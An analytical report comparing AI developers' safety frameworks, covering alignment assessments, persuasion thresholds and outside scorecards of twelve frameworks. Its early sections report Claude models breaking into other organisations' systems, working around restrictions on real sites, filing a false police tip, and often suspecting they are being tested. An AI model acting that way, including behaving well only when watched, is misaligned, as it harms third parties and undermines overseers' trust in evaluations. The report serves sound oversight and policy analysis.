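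Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the order of training matters too. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave. This substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents. Two models could then be trained on the same examples of good conduct and adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents, so a developer cannot infer a model's values from those examples.

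Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in December, when Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalize and a more obvious one does not. But it weakens any argument that Claude will behave well in new situations because Anthropic trained it to. It matters most for Claim 4, because training that works only in narrow contexts is a likely cause of context-dependent misalignment.

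Anthropic says it is unlikely to have trained its models to fit the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz worries that this could happen indirectly, because people who know how they will measure a model tend to steer towards the measure. The same concern appears in Claude's own review of the argument. Keeping some audits secret from the staff who design the training would help, but it would not stop a model from recognising an audit it had not seen before.

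### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

Such a high rate makes good behaviour in these evaluations weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, but it does not by itself show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. The model may consider that possibility without believing it, and if it were equally suspicious in ordinary work, it would have no reason to treat the test differently. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often the model has the same suspicion when it works for real users, and whether its behaviour changes when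 researchers remove the suspicion.

Anthropic had listed this as a limitation in August, saying that awareness of evaluations might be more common than it believed. It argues that its assessment can withstand some awareness. Mowshowitz replies that awareness undermines the assessment most when a model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well when observed. This is a good objection, since the assessment is meant to detect such models.

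Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has also questioned how reliable these assessments are. It quotes Anthropic's April conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". That was a very strong claim to base on tests, and the August wording is more careful. Redwood considers the assessments not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, developers have some time to improve the tests before much depends on them.

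### Unintended actions on real systems

Incidents outside controlled tests provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had left out its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such evaluations.

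Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. A search this wide is reassuring about the number of incidents. But at least one break-in went unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had a record of it, which counts against Claim 5.

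A model that believes it is being tested may hide bad behaviour. The cases show that it may also attack a real system if it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. Here the testers had given Claude good reason to believe it was in one. Even so, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents not only to poor operational security but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it treats as alignment problems.

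On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

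These incidents are broadly consistent with Claim 2, since the models seem to have been pursuing their tasks rather than a hidden plan. But this is less reassuring than the Risk Report suggests. The report's pathways mostly involve deliberate sabotage, and Mowshowitz argues that they neglect the harm an AI can do incidentally while pursuing something else. An agent that treats restrictions as obstacles can do a lot of damage without intending to, particularly if it has the same access as a staff member. Anthropic should probably add a separate pathway for incidental harm, with its own risk estimate.

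### Misalignment in the other frameworks

OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment, which comes up only when a model reaches a threshold for another danger, such as hacking. This connects the evidence to a decision about a particular model more directly than Anthropic's policy does. But it also means OpenAI does not have to make a case about a model whose tendencies are worrying but whose abilities are below every threshold.

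Google DeepMind's approach is closer to Anthropic's, because it assesses misalignment in its own right through its tracked level for stealth. Alignment evidence alone can be enough for Google's assessment, whereas Anthropic has to combine it with other evidence in a published estimate of the overall risk. Anthropic publishes the most reasoning for outsiders to examine, but Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed it for METR, had only Anthropic's own report to work from.

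Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* identifies a gap in several developers' documents. Misalignment might spread through a deployed system during use, so a model that passed its tests before release could become less safe afterwards. Anthropic discussed this in its Mythos report, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis, but the overall risk assessment did not refer to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card did not cover it, although the card had considerably more evidence about monitoring. Meta's Muse Spark report combined the evidence into an overall view of loss-of-control risk but did not mention such spread either.

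None of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specifies an alignment test result that would block a release, partly because a fixed pass mark would give developers a reason to train for the test. A developer could avoid this problem by committing in advance to how it would respond to a type of finding. For example, it could commit to withdrawing a model's access to safety research if an audit finds that the model has hidden its actions from a monitor.

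## Persuasion and the border between catastrophic and societal harm

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover biological weapons, automated research and misalignment in some way, but the companies disagree about persuasion. OpenAI set thresholds for it in December 2023 and removed them in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and Anthropic has never had one. In May 2026 OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document for regulators. The companies disagree mostly about whether to test how persuasive a model is before releasing it or to rely on usage rules, monitoring and research on society.

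### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) measured persuasion by the human effort a model could replace. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is usually rare and takes a lot of work. A model could make any material up to its own level of persuasiveness almost free to produce.

| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reasoning |
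|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Comparable to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

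At the time, OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A high rating for persuasion alone could therefore have blocked a model's release. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and several later models medium for persuasion, the highest level that allowed deployment.

The scale would have been hard to apply. OpenAI gave no example of a country-wide change agent, and the step from an op-ed to such a person is so large that a model could become far more persuasive than most writers without reaching High. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence.

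### Why OpenAI removed the category

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that many AI persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking. It said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also mentioned its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

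OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion seems to meet the novelty criterion, because a model would make it far cheaper than it was in 2021. Severity is harder to establish, since a manipulated election may involve no deaths, injuries or economic losses. Persuasion is most likely to fail the last criterion, which requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. But a remedy depends on people noticing the harm, and those a model has persuaded may not notice it.

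OpenAI's argument is also much stronger for mass persuasion than for persuasion aimed at one person. Records of origin can help voters recognise a fake video, and investigators can look for networks of accounts that push the same message. Neither helps much if a model talks an engineer into giving up a password in a private conversation. The 2023 category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into granting access or revealing information). Version 2 still includes both, with social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, but these are Research Categories and have no thresholds.

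Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake, since language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

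An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

Radsch is probably right about who is most vulnerable, but her examples fit usage rules better than a catastrophic threshold, since a model could harm a child without being able to swing an election. Bogen's objection is more serious, because OpenAI removed the limit when its models were one level below it. But keeping the category would not have preserved the old limit, since under version 2 a High rating for persuasion would have required safeguards and a published test result, and probably nothing more.

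### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google sets its critical level at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

This definition is stricter than OpenAI's High level in one respect, because it requires the potential for severe harm as well as persuasive ability. A model could be as persuasive as a gifted politician and still fall below Google's threshold if nobody could use that ability to cause severe harm. Google's definition is also easier to investigate, since researchers can measure changes in beliefs or behaviour but would struggle to recruit a country-wide change agent for the comparison OpenAI's level requires.

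Google agrees with much of what OpenAI says about persuasion. It expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it recommends against security measures that would substantially hold back innovation. But Google uses these arguments to decide how strong the security should be, while OpenAI uses similar ones to leave persuasion out of its framework altogether. On paper, manipulation can stop a release at Google, because a Gemini model that reached its capability level for manipulation would need a safety case and internal approval before external release.

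Google's threshold is tentative, and the company says it may change substantially. It covers only misuse, meaning people using a model to manipulate others. If any of Google's levels covers a model that manipulates its own overseers, it is the one for stealth.

### How researchers test for manipulation

Persuading people is not always harmful. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measured only whether people changed their minds would count this ability as dangerous.

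*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how far the model changes what participants believe and do, and propensity is how readily it uses manipulative techniques. The researchers also looked for a direct association between particular techniques and what participants went on to think or do, which might show whether a model that manipulates more also succeeds more.

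They ran several experiments on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They gave some decisions real stakes, because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds and then act as before. The work builds on the tests Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, adding results for propensity and more detail on each subject and country.

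For a misuse threshold, a model's efficacy at manipulating people matters more than its propensity to do so. Someone running an influence campaign would tell the model to manipulate people, so a low propensity in ordinary use would offer little protection unless the model also refused such instructions. Propensity matters more for everyday users, who have not asked for manipulation and may not recognise it.

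It is harder to judge from an experiment whether persuasion could cause harm on a severe scale. In an election with 10 million votes, a margin of one percentage point is 100,000 votes, and it would disappear if about 50,000 people switched sides. A model that changed the vote of one person in 100 would have to talk to 5 million people, which few human campaigns could afford but a model might do cheaply. Yet an experiment with a few hundred participants could easily miss an effect of one vote in 100. Researchers would also have to know whether the effect lasted until polling day and whether the other side was using a model too.

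These difficulties support the anonymous researcher's point about testing, but testing can still be useful. Early biology tests also left it unclear how much a model would help with a real weapon, and developers still used them as a reason for caution. A test for manipulation could serve the same purpose if a company decided beforehand what result would make it add safeguards.

### Manipulation returns for regulators

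OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for Californian and European regulators, covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

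OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates the probability and severity of harm for every risk except manipulation. It says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

Immaturity alone can't explain why OpenAI didn't write tiers for persuasion. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, but it still wrote them down, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. It could have done the same for persuasion by adapting its 2023 levels.

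The missing tiers also affect the decision to release. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it reviews the tiers for each risk when it decides what is acceptable. Manipulation has no tiers for the reviewers to consult. They could still object to a model on other evidence, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence would be enough.

The new document did not reverse the April 2025 decision. Persuasion is still not in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore seems to have started covering manipulation again in response to regulation, probably European, since California defines catastrophe by deaths and financial damage from a single incident.

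### Usage policies and research on society

When companies leave a risk out of their frameworks, other staff deal with it by other methods, mostly once people are using the model.

| Work | Method | What the company publishes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: political influence | Limits on campaigning and lobbying; investigations of misuse | Reports on operations it has disrupted | None specified; investigators can act against users |
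| OpenAI: teenagers and violence | Narrower answers for people it classifies as teens; safeguards across ChatGPT | Announcements of new protections | None specified; OpenAI changes the product in service |
| Anthropic: usage policy | Rules for customers, with bans for breaking them | Counts of banned accounts and appeals | None specified; Anthropic can withdraw a user's access |
| Anthropic: societal impacts | Research on how people use Claude and what follows | Studies, including the Economic Index on AI at work | None in the scaling policy |

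OpenAI's changes for teenagers show how this kind of work proceeds. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that it would restrict what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. It would also limit the model's reconstructions of past mass attacks, and it expected to begin introducing the changes within weeks. No model had to reach a threshold first, which is an advantage when a company finds a problem it had not foreseen, but users do not have this protection until the changes are introduced.

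OpenAI moved another part of the persuasion problem to its Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has since reorganised the document around five values, one of which is to facilitate human agency. For instance, the model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This is a good principle for a persuasive assistant, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. Such cases are common in persuasion, since the same sentence can be honest advice from one speaker and pressure from another.

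A specification sets out how a model should behave, while a capability threshold concerns what somebody could make it do. If the people running a campaign used a jailbreak to get past the model's training, the Model Spec would offer no further protection, and OpenAI would depend on its investigators to notice. They may well notice a large campaign, but a short one in the last days before an election could be over by the time they did.

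OpenAI also says that it studies emotional well-being and bias in its products. Such research can find harms that a test for catastrophe would miss, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several months. It is poorly suited to release decisions because nobody can observe months of use of an unreleased model. A company could still use findings from one model to set conditions for the next.

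### What Anthropic leaves to other policies

Anthropic says in its scaling policy that its usage policy and societal impacts research "address other concerns". When it announced version 2.0 of the scaling policy in October 2024, it said the usage policy prohibits spreading misinformation, inciting violence or hatred, and engaging in fraudulent or abusive practices, and that the research examines the broader effects of its models on society.

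The information Anthropic publishes only partly supports this claim. Its counts of banned accounts and appeals show that it enforces the rules, but not how much abuse it misses. The Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude in different kinds of work, helps economists and governments understand what is happening to jobs. But measuring a change in the labour market does not address it the way a classifier addresses a request for help with a weapon. The scaling policy does not require Anthropic to consider this research in a Risk Report, or to act if the findings are bad.

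Anthropic could hardly promise to stop releasing models whenever they affected employment, and many of the effects may be welcome. It could instead promise, for example, to publish what its research on society implies for each major release and how management responded. The research would then be part of the release decision without every finding blocking a release.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a clearer border. It was limited to direct damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". The current policy has a threshold for automated research, partly because fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power, which is an indirect, societal process in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's current definition of catastrophe also includes the fundamental destabilisation of global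 systems, which mass manipulation could conceivably cause. That the harm is indirect is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to leave persuasion out, and Anthropic gives no other reason specific to persuasion.

### The argument over scope

Companies defend narrow frameworks mainly as a way to keep attention on what matters most. OpenAI says it set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on its most central measures rather than expand to cover every obligation the company has. A single committee that had to rule on pandemics, biased answers and unhealthy attachment to chatbots would probably spend most of its time on the more frequent problems.

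A narrow scope also makes strict rules easier to accept. A company might agree to halt development over a model that could help kill thousands of people, but no company would do so over every model that could write propaganda. If a framework covered both, the company would be tempted to write rules loose enough to accept for propaganda and apply them to mass-casualty risks too.

Critics can answer that harm does not have to arrive all at once to be catastrophic. Suppose that fraudsters use a persuasive model to take $200 each from 10 million people. The total is $2 billion, twice the amount in California's definition of a catastrophe, but no single incident is close to that amount. Damage to elections or public trust could build up in the same way, and nobody can put a dollar value on it. The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that monitoring may catch such harm while it is still small,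 but this works only if someone is responsible for adding up the incidents and has the authority to act on the total. None of the arrangements described here clearly gives anyone that authority.

Companies also have a weaker case now for leaving other dangers out of their frameworks to keep the rules strict, because the rules on weapons and hacking have become less binding. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, and both OpenAI and Google allow themselves to adjust safeguards based on what their competitors do.

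Unemployment and loneliness fit poorly in a catastrophic-risk framework because the usual tests before release would reveal little about either. Persuasion fits better because researchers can measure at least part of it before release, and because its most extreme form, a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, would be dangerous from the first day. It would be sensible to handle influence campaigns and political advertising mainly through usage rules and monitoring, and to keep a capability threshold for the extreme form and for manipulation of people with access to critical systems.

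OpenAI's Research Categories are a suitable place for a danger that the company cannot yet measure well. They already include nuclear and radiological weapons, even though OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Adding persuasion would commit OpenAI to developing threat models and tests for it, but would not block any release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023, when it still included persuasion.

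## SaferAI's scoring of twelve frameworks from their published text

Outsiders who cannot see a company's models or records can still compare its published framework with a list of what a good one should contain. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, did this for the twelve frameworks that METR had compared but not scored. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent.

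### How a score is built up

SaferAI took its standard from an earlier paper that adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. Three of the six people who wrote that paper also worked on the scoring, so SaferAI was largely measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

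The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it is near the limit;
- risk treatment: its safeguards, its evidence that they are good enough, and its monitoring;
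- risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who checks.

SaferAI scored each criterion against a checklist, giving it 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, with less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They published their reasoning, the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. They read only the frameworks, so a jailbreak rate in a research paper or a test result in a system card earned no credit.

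Meta's score for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, shows how SaferAI calculates its ratings. SaferAI gives equal weight to three criteria: whether the company has defined its tolerance in words, whether it has done so at least partly with probabilities, and whether it has done so fully as severity multiplied by probability. Meta got 75, 10 and 0, which average about 28. That average makes up 80 percent of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20 percent is for the process of choosing one, where Meta got 0, so its score is 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0, or about 22. Setting a tolerance makes up 35 percent of the risk analysis and evaluation dimension. Meta scored 29 on the rest, so its score for the dimension is 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29, or about 27. Its overall score of 21 percent is the average of this and its 23, 20 and 15 in the other dimensions.

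SaferAI uses so many criteria that even a very important promise barely affects the total. It scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause, and gave it 50 on the criterion for halting work when safeguards fall short, which is worth 3.25 percent of the total. If Anthropic had deleted the promise and changed nothing else, it would have lost about 1.6 points and still come within a point of OpenAI. The score on that criterion is therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether a company has promised to stop.

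### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
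| Nvidia | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Several governance criteria are worth 2.5 percent of the total each, and moving Anthropic down one step on two of them would be enough to put OpenAI first. G42's third place needs a different caution. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and a framework written with the scorer's help could be expected to score well.

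The areas where companies scored lowest are more informative than the ranking. Nine companies scored zero for looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored no more than 10. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a workstream to look for such risks, but version 2 left it out. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's current policy would probably earn some credit on this point because it lets reviewers of some Risk Reports publish criticism.

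Every company also scored below 25 percent on setting a risk tolerance. SaferAI's example of a good tolerance is a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm but does not give the probability it would accept. A stated probability would make a company's decisions much easier to criticise, but it would be hard to apply. For example, the top of Anthropic's estimated range for biological weapons is 400 times the bottom. Aviation regulators can check such estimates against long accident records, which AI companies don't have.

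The last row of the table gives a fairer benchmark, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice already in use. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and applying the usual weights. The benchmark is 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is by far the largest in governance, 75 percent against 20, probably because companies have not adopted the risk committees and audits that are familiar from other industries. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice scores only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out good methods.

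On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest. G42, for instance, promises annual external audits, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. These examples suggest that such measures are practical. However, a company whose models are far from dangerous can make many promises that it won't have to act on soon.

### The nine other frameworks

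The table describes the frameworks in the versions that SaferAI scored.

| Company | Risk areas | Thresholds | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | A model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | None in the thresholds |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Mainly benchmark results | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse; a dishonesty rate below one in two |
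| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Risk levels for each capability | Fresh tests at least every six months |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research | One per area | None, though controlled trials would measure uplift |
| Nvidia | Include cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and discrimination | None | Risk scored as likelihood × severity × observability |
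| G42 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | Capability levels tied to four levels of safeguards | Internal reports at least every six months |
| Magic | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; AI research; autonomous replication | Benchmark scores | Tests every quarter |
| Naver | Misuse, including weapons; loss of control | None | Tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance |
| Cohere | Include malware and discrimination | None | None; harms rated from low to very high |

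Companies use most of these numbers to set how often they will test a model, and few to define what result would make them act. A model reaches Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, if it gives "material uplift" beyond public tools, enough for a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably or for a moderately skilled hacker to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Amazon does not say how much uplift is material, so one could argue either way about whether the factor of 1.4 estimated in the 153-novice trial counts.

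Cohere is the only one of the nine that argues at length against covering some of the usual dangers. It leaves out radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and autonomous replication because it considers the methods for studying them immature. That is a reasonable description of the research but a weak reason to exclude a danger, since a company can watch for a danger it cannot yet measure.

At least five of the twelve frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them. Anthropic's is now at version 3.4 and Google's is at version 3.1. Microsoft published a new version in February 2026 and wrote in it that it expects to keep revising the framework significantly.

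Of the other three, Meta made the most substantial changes. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development". In version 2, published as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the corresponding sentence refers only to measures in a table. Meta still writes elsewhere that it would develop or deploy such a model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", so it still places a condition on development, but states it less bluntly.

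Other parts of version 2 are stricter. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Under the old wording, a very dangerous model could fall below the threshold because a rival's model was just as capable. Meta has also added loss of control as a risk, a director responsible for risk assessment, and a report for each frontier release that explains the decision to deploy. SaferAI had criticised the old version on all these points except the reports, so Meta would probably score higher now, even with the weaker sentence about stopping.

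xAI (2025) published a draft in February of that year and planned an update within three months. The final version took six. In the meantime xAI released Grok 4, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final version no longer contained those thresholds. xAI's explanation of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon is nevertheless among the most detailed in any framework, and names outside bodies that helped with it. xAI (2025) issued another version in December to comply with California law, and a further one, xAI (2026), draws on the European Union's code of practice.

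### What a close reading can find

This method is probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same framework. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer than version 2.0 in several places, although the company said it had sharpened its definitions. Version 2.0 gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and shortened a list of the evidence Google would monitor after release to "post-market monitoring".

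xAI made similar changes between its draft and final versions. It had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, and later said only that it might show them unredacted documents. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and later wrote that it "may notify" them. A company can have good reasons for such changes, but neither company published a list of changes with its reasons. Anthropic did explain at length why it gave up its promise to pause, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that openness is feasible.

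The method depends on careful reading, and Stelling and colleagues sometimes make mistakes. In their summary of Google DeepMind, they still praise the three councils, although their own comparison shows that version 3.0 removed them. They credit Nvidia with a robust method of risk modelling but also list a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses. Outsiders can find these mistakes because Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning.

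### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute uses much broader evidence for its AI Safety Index. In the latest edition, from summer 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June, along with a survey of the companies. Five companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026); Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

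| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

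The panel judged the frameworks less harshly than SaferAI did, but found that they have "weak teeth". It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and wants Google to say which internal body can halt a deployment without executive approval. It found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI published its latest framework at the end of June, too late for the panel to consider.

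SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the panel graded Google well above Meta overall and slightly above it on frameworks. The overall grades include research and product safety, which SaferAI deliberately left out, and the two groups read different versions of the frameworks. The panel gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks even though the company has not published one. The institute says the rating largely reflects Chinese regulation.

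Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but they may share some assumptions, so they may not be independent confirmation of each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet from the previous November, has a section called "Setting a Risk Tolerance", which is also a heading in SaferAI's list of criteria. The panel's grades are harder to check than SaferAI's scores, because each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

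### The promises made at the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure companies' conduct. Fifteen companies had agreed to eight commitments in 2023, on subjects such as red teaming, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

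The sixteen companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Security for model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Those eleven may still have protected their weights. The companies had not promised to publish evidence on security and had some reason to keep it secret, and a few of them hardly develop models at all. Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

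Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point on child protection by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of whether they kept their commitments. Its best recommendation, which follows from this problem, is that a voluntary commitment should specify what would count as keeping it and require the company to report on its progress, for instance after six months.

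### Do the scores reward good writing?

A company can raise its SaferAI score by describing its practices in more detail, without changing any of them. Amazon got the highest mark for security measures, 74 percent, partly for nearly three pages of description that name its encryption standards. Those details show that Amazon has thought about security, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a bribed employee could copy a model's weights. A company could also define a threshold clearly, set it far too high, and still score well, because the reviewers score whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good.

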